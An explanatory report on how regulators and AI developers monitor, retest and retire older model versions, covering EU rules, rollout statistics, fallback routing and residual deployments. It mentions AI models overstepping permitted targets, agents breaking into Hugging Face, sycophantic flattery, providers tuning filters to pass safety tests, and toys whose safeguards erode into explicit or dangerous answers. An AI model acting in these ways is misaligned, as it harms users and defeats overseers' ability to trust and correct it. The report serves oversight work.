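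Between full assessments, providers must run lighter tests, which can be automated, at "trigger points" that they choose and justify in their safety frameworks. They can base these points on time, user access, computing power or other factors. One provider might test its old versions every year, while another might choose points that an unchanged version never reaches. The AI Office receives the frameworks and can ask for an explanation.

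The Code's definition of a model affects how much attention an older version gets. It generally includes all the versions that together create the systemic risk, such as the most advanced versions, copies of them that have few safeguards, and any widely used versions. An old version with millions of users would count, but one that only a few customers still use might not, even if it has the weakest filters. The provider must still list the versions on the market in its Model Report and describe how their safeguards and risks differ.

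Older models could also fall outside the Code. The independent experts who led the drafting of this chapter urged the Commission to apply the chapter's duties only to risks specific to the most advanced capabilities. They had assumed the chapter would cover 5 to 15 providers, and warned that hundreds of models could pass the AI Act's computation threshold within a few years. If the Commission followed their advice, a provider could lose its obligations for a model because competing models had improved, even though the model's own risk had not fallen.

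### "Similarly safe or safer" models

The Code lets a provider avoid some work by comparing a model with a "safe reference model". The reference model must have been on the market before the Commission published the chapter in July 2025, or have passed the Code's full risk assessment. The provider must also know enough about the reference model and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

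A second model counts as similarly safe or safer for a particular risk if it meets all of these conditions:

1. The provider can't reasonably foresee a materially different way for the model to cause that kind of harm.
2. The model scores no higher than the reference on quick tests of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from negligible differences.
3. No known difference in its capabilities, behaviour or safeguards would materially increase the risk.

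A model that qualifies doesn't need an independent outside evaluation for that risk, and its provider doesn't have to give outside evaluators free access to study it. If it qualifies for every risk the provider has identified, it is also exempt from six-monthly updates.

Under the third condition, providers cannot assume that weaker models are safer. GPT-5.6 Sol might score below GPT-6 Astra on every capability test, but its tendency to overstep permitted targets would probably disqualify it for the risk of losing control. The condition also gives providers some reason to put their newest filters on old versions, since the filters could help those versions qualify.

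The rule for models released before the chapter is harder to justify. OpenAI's o3, which the drafters named as one of the most advanced models on the EU market at the time, could serve as a reference without having gone through the Code's assessment. A provider could use o3 to exempt another model from some tests. If new evidence showed that o3's risks were unacceptable, the provider would have six months to find another reference or complete the work it had skipped. Such evidence would act as an event trigger for every model that relied on o3, but six months is a long time if attackers are already using the weakness.

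### Abraham and Bucknall's three triggers

Abraham and Bucknall argue that words such as "material" and "substantial" leave providers too much discretion. They propose tying each duty to a more specific kind of change.

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A change shifts benchmark scores or refusals past a threshold, or adds a dangerous ability | Fully evaluate the model again |
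| Drift | Answers to a large set of prompts shift past a threshold while the model's name stays the same | Update the documentation |
| Component | The provider changes the system prompt, filters, search components, routing, tools, computing power per answer, or the way the system splits text into tokens | Log and disclose the change within a fixed period |

Abraham and Bucknall call their numerical thresholds illustrative, and the definitions refer to a "defined" or "calibrated" threshold without giving a number. They also leave open which behaviours should matter. Someone would have to decide, for example, whether a three-point fall in refusals is acceptable if the model has become more useful to doctors.

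The proposal's main advantage is that it covers filters and routers as well as weights. But it requires only disclosure when a component changes, even though giving an old model a web browser may increase its risk more than a measurable drift in its writing style would. The capability trigger would catch the added risk only if someone tested the model with the browser connected. Requiring a short automated test after each important component change would close this gap.

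All three triggers also require a change in the system or its answers. Publishing a new jailbreak for an old version changes neither. The model will still refuse the prompts in a fixed safety test written before the jailbreak, so none of the triggers will apply.

Abraham and Bucknall worry that providers will optimise for the tests while the model's behaviour changes outside them. A provider could do this with an old version without retraining it, by tuning a filter to catch the test prompts. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the tests regularly, or giving qualified outsiders prompts that providers can't see, but they expect these measures only to reduce the problem. Their proposal also applies mainly to models that a provider hosts.

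They expect providers to resist because of the costs, the greater exposure to audits and the loss of flexibility. They reply that aviation, pharmaceuticals and medical devices already have rules for disclosing changes and retesting. Such rules are therefore possible, but an AI provider may adjust its filters far more often than a drug company changes a drug, so a similar rule would need a much cheaper test.

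### One old version, four events

Suppose a provider released a closed model in September 2025 and it is now March 2027. The model has systemic risk, and several of the provider's newer models have overtaken it. It came out after the AI Act's cut-off, so assume it has no grace period. The table shows whether each document would require a new test if that document applied to the provider.

| Event | Anthropic | OpenAI | European Commission (the Code) | Abraham and Bucknall |
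|---|---|---|---|---|
| The provider gives the model a web browser | No, but the next Risk Report covers the model | Only if existing reports no longer apply | Yes, before launch, if the change is material | Only if capabilities shift; otherwise disclosure |
| A researcher publishes a jailbreak | No, but work on safeguards continues | Review of safeguards, with no explicit test | Yes, if it undermines the case that the risk is acceptable | No |
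| The provider loosens a filter | No, but the next Risk Report covers noteworthy changes | Only if existing reports no longer apply | Yes, before launch, if the change is material | Only if refusals shift; otherwise disclosure |
| The provider releases a more capable successor | No | No | No | No |

The Code requires the most testing, but each "yes" depends on the provider's initial judgement of what is material. The provider can also reuse old results where they are still appropriate. If a customer rather than the provider connects the browser, a material change in use is still grounds for an update under the Code, but the provider has to find out about it.

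None of the documents requires a provider to test an old version just because it has released a new one. Yet a release is often the easiest time to do so, since the provider already has the tests, staff and computers ready. OpenAI, for example, ran its new overstepping test on Sol as well as Astra. The Code comes closest to requiring such retesting, because it can treat a major improvement in testing methods as grounds for updating an older model's report. A simpler rule would require a developer that builds an important new safety test to run it on every version it still serves.

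### The cost of testing every version

Fully evaluating every old version would take a lot of staff time. The European Commission's Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations, and requires every provider to assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. At 20 days for each risk, one round for the twelve GPT generations in OpenAI's API would take one team 960 business days, and two rounds a year would keep about eight teams busy full time. The real figure would probably be lower, because a team can reuse much of its work from one version when it tests the next.

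Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring of how people use its models adds about 20% to its computing needs. If the same percentage applied to an old model, monitoring would cost less as customers left, whereas a full evaluation would cost the same however many remained.

A tiered scheme can reduce the cost of evaluation by starting with cheap tests and continuing only when they find something. OpenAI already separates automated "scalable evaluations" from "deep dives", which can include expert attacks and laboratory studies. It sets a score in advance for each automated test that indicates a possible problem. A similar scheme for older versions could work like this:

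| Test | When to run it | When to go further |
|---|---|---|
| Compare answers with stored ones to detect a change | Every day | The version appears to have changed |
| Run automated safety tests, including newly published jailbreaks | Every six months, and after any important change or incident | A result crosses a limit set in advance |
| Have experts test the risk in question with the tools customers use | After a worrying automated result | The risk has materially increased |
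| Evaluate the whole model again | After a worrying expert result | – |

To see the possible saving, suppose that a round of automated tests costs 1 unit, an expert test 10 and a full evaluation 100. If 20% of automated rounds lead to an expert test, and a tenth of those lead to a full evaluation, the average cost per round is

1 + (0.20 × 10) + (0.02 × 100) = 5 units

This is a twentieth of the cost of running a full evaluation every time. The numbers are invented, but they show that the saving depends mainly on how rarely the cheap tests raise an alarm.

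The automated tests also limit what the scheme can find. If they catch 80% of dangerous changes and the expert tests catch 90% of those, the scheme detects only 72%. Automated tests are especially likely to miss dangerous changes if they use poor prompts or software. Anthropic found that some evaluations in the first year of its policy lacked basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.

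OpenAI uses periodic deep dives to check its automated tests. A regulator or outside auditor could do the same for older models by picking one at random each year for a full evaluation, even if its automated results looked fine. The provider would not know in advance which version to prepare, and the result would suggest how much the automated tests were missing.

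## Staged rollout and the period when two versions run together

A provider can also learn about an old version from ordinary use. After most releases, people use both the old and new versions for a while, so the provider can compare how they behave on similar work in the same week. How much it learns depends on who gets the new version first and who decides that.

### Three ways to stage a rollout

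In a staged rollout, a provider gives a new version to successive groups of users, or releases its features one after another. The simplest way is to move a small share of accounts first and then expand, for example from 1% to 5%, then 25% and finally everyone. Any fault in the new version then affects few people at first, and if the accounts are picked at random, the early group resembles the rest of the users.

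A provider can instead start with selected users, such as organisations whose identity it has checked. This makes sense for a model that could do serious damage if misused. But a bank's security team uses a model very differently from a student, so the provider learns little from the team about what will happen once students have access.

The provider can also release a model widely but hold back some features, such as web browsing or fine-tuning. Everyone then uses the same version, though in different deployments. If nobody could use a feature during a month without incidents, that month provides no evidence about the feature.

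In an ordinary overlap, by contrast, both versions are fully available and each customer picks one. For example, OpenAI's API has offered both GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 since November 2025. Overlaps usually last much longer than staged rollouts and produce far more data, but the data is harder to interpret because customers chose which version to use.

### Comparing the two versions

To find out whether a new version causes more harm than the old one, a provider might move a random 5% of its accounts to the new version. It should move whole accounts rather than single requests, because a conversation that switches between versions mixes their effects.

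Next, it checks that the assignment worked. With 200,000 accounts, about 10,000 should have moved, with a standard deviation of

√(200,000 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 97

If 10,600 accounts are on the new version, that is six standard deviations above the expected number, and a software fault is a much more likely explanation than chance. The fault may have moved heavy users more often than others. The provider can also compare the two groups' incident rates in the month before the rollout. Everyone used the old version then, so a large difference would have to come from the users.

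The provider also has to count incidents the same way for both versions. If OpenAI's misalignment monitoring covers GPT-6 Astra but not GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, a simple count of alerts could make Astra look worse.

Say that in one day the new version handles 1 million conversations with 30 serious incidents, while the old version handles 19 million with 380, or 20 per million. If both versions had the same true rate, the standard error of the difference, in incidents per million, would be

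√(20.5 × (1 + 1/19)) ≈ 4.6

Here 20.5 is the rate for both versions combined. The observed gap of 10 is a little over two standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about 3% of the time. The real uncertainty is somewhat greater because one person can cause several incidents.

On that evidence, the provider could keep the new version at 5% for another day. If the rates stayed the same, the gap would grow to about three standard errors, and stopping would be easy to justify. If the gap disappeared, the provider could widen the rollout. It should set these limits in advance, since a team that has already announced a launch date will be tempted to explain away a bad number. Some incidents are serious enough to stop a rollout without any statistics. The rarest harms may not appear at all with so little traffic.

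Running both versions at once also helps a provider distinguish the new model's effects from those of outside events. If someone publishes a jailbreak on the day of the rollout, incidents may rise on both versions. A provider that compared this week's new version with last week's old one might blame the new model. Running both also gives the provider a recent incident rate for the old version, from a large and varied group of users, to use as a baseline after most of them have stopped using it.

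### Why self-selected users spoil the comparison

The method fails if users choose their own version. Enthusiasts tend to switch first, and some of them like to test a model's limits. Suppose enthusiasts have 100,000 of a million conversations, and the new version causes 20% fewer incidents than the old one among both enthusiasts and ordinary users.

| Users | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
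| Ordinary users | 860 incidents in 860,000 conversations (10 per 10,000) | 32 in 40,000 (8 per 10,000) |
| Enthusiasts | 400 in 40,000 (100 per 10,000) | 480 in 60,000 (80 per 10,000) |
| Everyone | 1,260 in 900,000 (14 per 10,000) | 512 in 100,000 (51 per 10,000) |

The new version is safer for both groups, but it looks more than three times as dangerous overall because enthusiasts account for 60% of its conversations and only about 4% of the old version's. If the provider had assigned people at random, both versions would have had about 10% enthusiasts, with rates of 19 per 10,000 for the old version and about 15 for the new one.

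The provider could correct the mistake by comparing enthusiasts only with other enthusiasts, but it would first have to identify them, perhaps from their behaviour before the release. It could also send the same requests to both versions and show users only one answer. Users' choice of version would then not affect the comparison, but the provider would not learn how the conversation would have continued after the hidden answer.

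Months later, self-selection affects the old version too. The customers who stay longest may be companies with one well-tested task, which would make the version look safe, or people who stay because its safeguards are easier to get around, which would make it look dangerous.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI staged Astra's release in September 2026 by user group and feature. *Path to Astra* (2026), which OpenAI published two days before the launch, announced that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

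OpenAI therefore limited the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the testers included the US government and companies in OpenAI's trusted access programme for cybersecurity, and that OpenAI declined to name the companies. Other users got the model without those features, at different times.

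| Group | Access in early September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Selected testers | Full cyber capabilities |
| Organisations in Daybreak, OpenAI's cybersecurity programme | Astra from 3 September |
| Paying ChatGPT subscribers | Astra by 5 September, in the Work and Codex products |
| Free users | None, and no date announced |

9to5Mac noted that OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 in a similar sequence. Even so, Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Apologises For 'Messy' ChatGPT-6 Astra Rollout* describes how the order angered Pro subscribers, who pay the most and were used to getting new models on launch day. Chief executive Sam Altman apologised, and OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux promised paying customers an extra reset of their usage limits for each day they waited. OpenAI had opened Astra to all paying customers by 5 September, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *奥尔特曼致歉“GPT-6 Astra AI上线混乱”* (2026).

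The stage for selected organisations therefore lasted about two days. OpenAI could have spotted an obvious fault in that time, but it could hardly have measured how Astra would behave for the public, because the first users were cybersecurity customers. A provider that compensates its customers for every day of waiting also has a reason to keep the stage short. The limit on cyber features did not have the same deadline and probably did more to reduce the risk.

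After the provider finishes its staged rollout, business customers can run their own. OpenAI lets customers' administrators restrict Astra to approved websites and desktop applications, then widen its access later.

### What Astra's delay meant for earlier models

OpenAI postponed Astra by several weeks after the Hugging Face breach while it rebuilt its safety tools, according to Free Press Journal. People who would have moved to Astra during the delay stayed on GPT-5.6 Sol or an older model. This probably led to more everyday accidents, such as deleting data or sharing a dashboard too widely, since Astra produced unintended outcomes 89% less often than Sol in a test by OpenAI.

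The delay's effect on misuse is harder to judge, because it kept people on Sol, which refused less often than Astra but could do much less damage. Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests and Sol refused 59%, according to *OpenAI prepares Astra with restricted access to advanced cyber capabilities*. But Astra scored 100% on a hacking benchmark where Sol scored 5.5%. Multiplying the share of requests each model did not refuse by its hacking score gives about 2% for Sol (0.41 × 0.055) and 8.5% for Astra (0.085 × 1). This is not a real estimate of risk, since the two numbers come from different tests, but it shows how a model with weaker refusals can still be less dangerous.

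The delay also explains only a small part of the time people spend on earlier models. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s most powerful AI model is now available*, Plus subscribers did not get Astra in ordinary chat at first, so the same person might use Astra for a programming task and an earlier model for a question. Free users never received Sol. About a month after Sol's launch, OpenAI gave them GPT-5.6 Luna, a lighter model.

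Later releases added versions without ending the overlap. Within twelve weeks of Astra's launch, OpenAI had added GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 but still served GPT-5.6. Astra had also become a legacy version by then, sooner than GPT-5 did.

### The rollback of GPT-4o in April 2025

If a rollout goes wrong, the provider can roll back, returning users to an older version. OpenAI did this in April 2025 after a GPT-4o update flattered users too much. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

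OpenAI had run an A/B test before the launch, in which a small group of users tried the update while others kept the old version. The users seemed to like it, and the automated tests mostly looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. It trusted the users' reactions and launched the update.

OpenAI's A/B test measured the wrong thing. It tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences, and how people used the model. OpenAI had also used thumbs ratings to train the update, so the flattery that training had encouraged could also improve the update's test results. A larger test with perfect random assignment would probably have given the same result, because people who enjoy flattery don't report it as an incident.

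OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday, which left little time to notice the problem. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable.

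Afterwards OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat problems of this kind as reasons to block a launch. It also planned an "alpha" phase for some updates, in which volunteers would try a model early and comment on it. Volunteers can describe odd behaviour that no metric covers. But because they chose to take part, OpenAI shouldn't use their reports to estimate how common a problem will be among other users.

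### Keeping an old version ready

A rollback returns all users to an old version within a day or so. In April 2025 that was fairly safe, because the old GPT-4o had been the main version until a few days earlier. A rollback after three months would be riskier, because attackers would have had that time to look for weaknesses in the old version, and engineers might have added their latest filters only to the new one.

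A version kept for rollback therefore needs current safeguards, and the provider needs to test the two together before an emergency. For example, Sol refused disallowed requests much less often than Astra, so if OpenAI had to return Astra's users to Sol, it would want the best available filters around Sol first. A filter built for a new model may also block too much or too little on an old one. A team that discovers this during a rollback has to either keep running the faulty new model or switch to an old one whose filter doesn't work properly.

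### The router in GPT-5

Users can also get answers from a weaker model without any rollback. GPT-5, which OpenAI launched in ChatGPT in August 2025, was a system of several models. According to OpenAI's system card, a router sent most questions to the fast gpt-5-main and harder ones to gpt-5-thinking. After a user reached a usage limit, smaller "mini" models answered the remaining questions.

The day after the launch, Altman wrote on X that the automatic switch between models had failed for part of the previous day, which had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". The models' weights had not changed, so someone who tested gpt-5-thinking through the API that day would have found nothing wrong. A monitor would have needed the router's records to explain the complaints. OpenAI had also removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu, so dissatisfied users could not return to it until OpenAI restored it soon afterward,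 following protests.

GPT-5's router sent requests only to new models, but in Anthropic's system, a user who selects a new model can get an answer from an old one.

### What "with fallback" means for Claude Opus 5.5

Fallback means sending a request to another model when the first one cannot or is not allowed to answer. Requests to Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September 2026, fall back when an automated classifier flags them as risky. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains that the classifiers check everything the model reads, including web pages and files, so text the user never typed can cause a switch. The subject of the request determines which model answers.

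| What the classifier flags | Model that answers |
|---|---|
| Higher-risk cybersecurity work, such as writing exploits | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Biology with both useful and dangerous applications, such as virology | Claude Opus 5 |
| A small set of tasks in building the most advanced language models | Claude Opus 5 |
| Attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning | None; Anthropic blocks the request |

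When Anthropic's own apps automatically switch a conversation to an older model, they show the user a notice and label the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. The conversation stays on the older model unless the user switches back. Users can turn off automatic switching, in which case the conversation pauses instead.

When a request is refused, API customers receive only the refusal unless they have set up fallback to another model. They can let Anthropic choose that model or name up to three themselves, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*. Any model they name must be on a permitted list, which for Opus 5.5 contains Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Fallback credit*. Only a refusal by a safety classifier triggers the switch, so if Opus 5.5 is overloaded, the customer gets an error.

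Each API response names the model that produced it, but some records are easy to misread. If a classifier interrupts a streamed answer, the older model can continue from the text already written, so one answer may contain the work of two models. For about an hour after a fallback, Anthropic may send requests in the same conversation straight to the older model. Those responses contain no marker for a switch because no model has refused, so a monitor has to check the model name and the usage record instead. A company that builds a product on the API receives this information but decides whether to show it to customers.

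When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, one safeguard could weaken or alter answers without the user's knowledge, as WinBuzzer (2026) reported. Anthropic apologised and replaced the hidden changes with a visible fallback to Opus 4.8. This also helped anyone monitoring the model, because they can test a named older model.

### An older model as a safeguard

When a classifier flags a biology request to Fable 5, the older Opus 5 answers it instead. Anthropic reasons that Opus 5, being weaker, cannot help a malicious user as much. Refusing every flagged request would be safer still, but it would also turn away researchers flagged by mistake.

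That reasoning depends on the older model staying weak at the task, even with new tools or better prompts. It also depends on the older model's safeguards, since Opus 4.8 can still refuse a request that it receives through fallback. Because a product's protection can depend on the weakest model it calls, Anthropic has to test Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 as parts of Opus 5.5's service, even if few people choose them directly.

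Fallback also changes the older model's traffic. Opus 4.8 now receives requests that newer models' classifiers have flagged as risky, so its incident rate could rise even if its weights and its direct users stayed the same. This has the same effect as self-selection, except that a classifier, rather than the user, sends the request to the older model. Anthropic can avoid mistaking this effect for a change in the model or its direct users by counting fallback requests separately from direct ones.

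### Test scores that combine two models

A test of a product with fallback may measure two models at once. For its published benchmarks, Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 with its normal safeguards on and let the older models finish the tasks that the classifiers flagged. In Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5.5*, the company notes that this probably lowered the scores. Zapier, a software company that ran one of the tests, did not use fallback and counted each intervention as a failure, which lowered the score further. If *f* is the share of tasks that fall back, the combined score is

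score = (1 − *f*) × new model's score on its tasks + *f* × older model's score on the rest

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, found that Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 on roughly 8% of the tasks in the company's main index, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. If Opus 4.8 scored 30 points lower on those tasks than Fable 5 would have, the overall score would fall by 2.4 points. Vals AI, another tester, published separate scores with and without the older model's answers. The same article explains that separating the two models' answers took work because the programming tool Claude Code recorded each switch in a log rather than in the answer.

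In a safety test, knowing which model gave a dangerous answer matters more than the average score. Inspect, a testing tool from UK AISI, records which model produced each answer. Its documentation lists Opus 4.8 as the only permitted fallback for Fable 5, but Anthropic's list now also includes Opus 5. The permitted models have apparently changed since Fable 5's launch, so two testers could test Fable 5 "with fallback" in different months and get some of their answers from different older models. Artificial Analysis (2026) avoided this confusion by labelling its launch result "Opus 4.8 as fallback model".

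## Deployments that escape monitoring

Anthropic knows when Opus 4.8 answers a request that a newer Claude model's safeguards have blocked, because it runs both models. Developers know much less about many other copies of their older models. A company may use an old model through a cloud host, train its own copy or build the model into a toy, and may keep using it long after most customers have switched to a newer one.

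A residual deployment is a legacy version that remains deployed after most users have moved on. GPT-5 did not become residual on the day OpenAI released GPT-5.1, since most customers were presumably still using the older model. There is no exact cutoff for the share of users remaining, and a monitor doesn't need one. Problems arise when few users are left to notice a fault and the developer has little reason to spend its engineers' time on the version.

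In the table, "supplier" means the company that runs the model for a customer, either the developer or a host. Contracts can change some of these answers, for example by letting a developer see a host's traffic.

| Kind | Who knows it exists | Who sees the requests | Who can add a safeguard | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model on a cloud host after its developer has retired it | The host, its customers and anyone who reads the host's list | The host and the customer | The host and the customer | The host |
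| Dedicated capacity after a public shutdown | The supplier and the customer | The customer, and usually the supplier | The supplier and the customer | The supplier, within the contract |
| Fine-tuned copy on a supplier's service | The supplier and the customer | The supplier and the customer | The supplier and the customer | Either of them |
| Downloaded weights | Whoever runs them | Whoever runs them | Whoever runs them | Whoever runs them |
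| Product tied to an old version | Its maker; the supplier sees an account but may not know what the product is | The maker and the supplier | The maker and the supplier | The maker, or the supplier by closing the account |
| Use inside the developer | The developer | The developer | The developer | The developer |

A developer that builds a better filter for its newest model can install it directly only where it runs the old version itself.

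### Hosts that keep a model longer than its developer

Anthropic retired Claude Haiku 3, which hosts list as Claude 3 Haiku, from its own API on 20 April 2026. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, listed it on Bedrock until 10 September. Abraham and Bucknall cite this 143-day gap as an example of how one model's dates can differ between platforms. The gap was longer in some places because AWS sets end dates by region. AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* gives Haiku's last day as 13 November in Seoul, Mumbai, Singapore, Zurich and São Paulo, and 27 November in Canada.

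Other hosts set their own dates. Google Cloud's *Model deprecations (MaaS)* lists an August shutdown date for Haiku, with access for existing customers only. Snowflake, a company that stores businesses' data and lets them run AI models on it, planned to keep Claude Sonnet 3.5 until the end of March 2026, according to its *Cortex model deprecations for April 2026* (2026).

| Model | Developer's retirement date | Host's last date | Gap |
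|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3 | 20 April 2026 | Google Cloud, 23 August 2026 | 125 days |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 20 April 2026 | Bedrock in most regions, 10 September 2026 | 143 days |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 20 April 2026 | Bedrock in Canada, 27 November 2026 | 221 days |
| Claude Sonnet 3 | 21 July 2025 | Bedrock in Canada, 27 November 2026 | 494 days |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 28 October 2025 | Snowflake, 31 March 2026 | 154 days |
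| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 28 October 2025 | Bedrock in Seoul, Mumbai and Singapore, 13 November 2026 | 381 days |
| Cohere command-r-03-2024 | 15 September 2025 | Bedrock, 19 August 2026 | 338 days |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2026 | Bedrock, 8 January 2027 (planned) | 156 days |

AWS's labels can also mislead customers into thinking that a developer still maintains a model. AWS calls a model "Active" when its developer is actively working on that version. But by AWS's own dates, it moved Cohere's model from Active to Legacy on 19 February 2026, five months after Cohere had retired it. In Canada, AWS moved Claude Sonnet 3 to Legacy almost 15 months after Anthropic had stopped serving it.

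Despite a gap of this kind, AWS can still monitor the model, because it runs the model and can log and filter its traffic. It also stops new customers from adopting a Legacy model and may cut off existing customers after 15 days without use, so it knows which accounts remain.

The weak point is communication between the companies. If Anthropic had learned of a new way to misuse Haiku in October 2026, it would have had to persuade AWS to act, because the model was no longer on Anthropic's own API. It might also have struggled to reach the people affected. Anthropic emails customers of its own API before retiring a model they use, but tells customers of cloud platforms to check the dates themselves. In November 2026 a customer on OpenAI's developer forum asked whether GPT-5 mini had a different retirement date on Microsoft's Azure.

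Other companies or institutions can also stand between a model's developer and its users. The University of Florida, for example, offers its students and staff models from several developers. Its *Model Lifecycle Policy* removes older generations from the university's chat tool at the end of a semester but keeps them available through its API, and recommends the API to anyone whose research or software depends on a particular version. An old model could therefore reach a student's app through a cloud host and then the university, without its developer knowing that the app exists.

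Companies can close these gaps by contract. AWS's *Model lifecycle*, which covers models launched on Bedrock since 7 September 2026, makes an exception for GPT-6.1 Sol. OpenAI's retirement terms apply to that model, including OpenAI's right to shorten the notice period for safety reasons. Most other models still have separate Bedrock dates.

### Private access after a public shutdown

Some models keep running after their public shutdown dates. OpenAI tells developers that in some cases they may be able to keep using a model by buying dedicated capacity (computing power reserved for one customer), and refers them to its sales team. AWS makes a similar exception for customers who have a private arrangement with the model's developer.

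A model may still be in use after its shutdown date, which shows only when the public lost access. OpenAI shut down GPT-4 in October 2026. If a bank or an airline had arranged to keep it, GPT-4 would still be answering requests today, and nobody outside OpenAI and that customer could tell. Outside testers couldn't detect changes to the model because they couldn't send it prompts.

Such a deployment may have only one customer but many users. A company that pays for its own capacity after a shutdown probably has a product it can't easily move to another version, and that product could serve millions of people. OpenAI and AWS could show outsiders how common such deployments are, without naming customers, by publishing a list of the retired versions they still run.

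### Fine-tuned copies

On OpenAI's API, a fine-tuned model shuts down when its base model does. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 will therefore stop working on 14 January 2027, unless OpenAI changes the date or a customer buys dedicated capacity.

While a model is in its Legacy period on AWS, customers can't start new fine-tuning, but those who tuned a copy earlier can still create new deployments of it. The number of deployments can therefore rise while AWS is phasing the model out.

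### Weights that nobody can recall

AWS plans to remove 26 models from Bedrock on 30 March 2027, including several of Meta's Llama models and Google's Gemma 3. Customers can download the weights of these models, so a customer who doesn't want to switch can run the same model on its own machines after that date. AWS would then no longer be able to log or filter that customer's traffic.

A developer can make a model harder to find by deleting the model file from its own website and asking other sites to remove it. It can also release a safer version and hope that people adopt it. But it can't delete or update copies on private servers. The European Commission's power to order a recall has the same limit. A provider could obey by withdrawing the model from its API and its download page, but it couldn't switch off copies running elsewhere.

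Whoever runs a downloaded model can still monitor it well. A hospital with its own copy of Llama 3 could log every request, add a filter and test the model each month. But an outsider can't tell this hospital from one that does no monitoring, and a criminal with the same weights does not want to be monitored.

### AI toys on older models

In *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) of the US PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group, reported disturbing conversations with AI toys. One of the toys, a $99 teddy bear called Kumma from the Singapore company FoloToy, told researchers where to find potentially dangerous objects and talked about sex in explicit terms. Kumma ran on GPT-4o, according to Bacon (2025) in *AI-powered children’s toys are here, but are they safe?* OpenAI suspended FoloToy for breaking its rules on protecting minors.

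Fox Business' *Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities* describes conversations with Kumma, a teddy bear running on GPT-4o, that lasted up to an hour, long enough for safeguards to fail. GPT-5 had been available in the API for three months by then. OpenAI told the outlet that GPT-5 had become much more reliable in long conversations and that GPT-4o was no longer ChatGPT's default model. Both facts were reassuring for ChatGPT users but made no difference to a child whose bear still ran on GPT-4o. GPT-4o was a legacy version, though it probably had too many users to count as residual.

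The Alilo Smart AI Bunny may be a better example of a residual deployment. According to its box, it uses GPT-4o mini, a model from July 2024 that OpenAI will shut down in January 2027. In a test for WSB-TV's *‘Would you like to learn how matches work?’*, the toy refused to say where matches were, but answered a similar question on another occasion. It also gave sexually explicit answers when PIRG tested it in 2025 and again in 2026, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). A parent can't confirm that the toy still uses GPT-4o mini, because the maker could have switched models since printing the box.

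These failures took time to appear. KERO's *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* reports that the bunny's safeguards began to weaken after about 20 minutes, and that another toy's, the GoLabs AI Panda's, began to weaken after 30 to 40 minutes. The panda also remembered earlier conversations, so turning it off and on again did not restore its safeguards. A monitor who samples single messages, or only the first few minutes of each conversation, could easily miss both problems.

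Amazon, Walmart and Macy's removed the toys that PIRG had flagged. *Amazon is pulling many AI toys from its store* (Ulanoff, 2026) reported on 3 December that Amazon was withdrawing many more and adding strict controls. Retailers can stop new sales, but the toys that families already own keep working. More than 155 child safety groups and experts had asked Amazon and eBay to warn those families and offer refunds. If a toy gets its answers over the internet, its maker can repair it remotely, which isn't possible for a toy with loose parts, and the model's supplier can cut it off.

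### Old versions inside the developer

Developers also use old versions themselves, at least to compare them with new ones, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 Sol in its overstepping test. These deployments are the easiest kind to monitor because the developer can see and stop everything in them, but they are also the hardest for outsiders to check.

Current commitments do little to help outsiders monitor old models that a company still uses internally. Anthropic's Risk Reports have to cover the models it has deployed publicly, so they could omit a retired model that only its staff use. Anthropic's separate rule for internal models will rarely apply to an old one. Internal use can still harm people outside the company, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

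### How long a rare harm can stay hidden

Even a supplier that monitors an old version carefully may learn very little, because so few people use it. As an invented example, suppose a supplier handles 100 million conversations a day, 0.1% of them on an old version. On both the old and the new version, one conversation in a million leads to a harmful event. The supplier checks a tenth of all conversations and recognises every harmful event in those it checks.

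The expected number of detections per day is

λ = *N* × *s* × *c* × *r*

Here *N* is the total number of conversations a day, *s* is the version's share of them, *c* is the share that the supplier checks and *r* is the rate of harmful events. If events happen independently, the chance of detecting none in *t* days is e^(−λ*t*). For a 95% chance of at least one detection, this has to fall to 5%, so

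*t* = ln 20 / λ ≈ 3 / λ

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations per day | 100,000 | 99.9 million |
| Conversations checked per day | 10,000 | 9.99 million |
| Expected detections per day | 0.01 | About 10 |
| Time for a 95% chance of one detection | 300 days | 7 hours |

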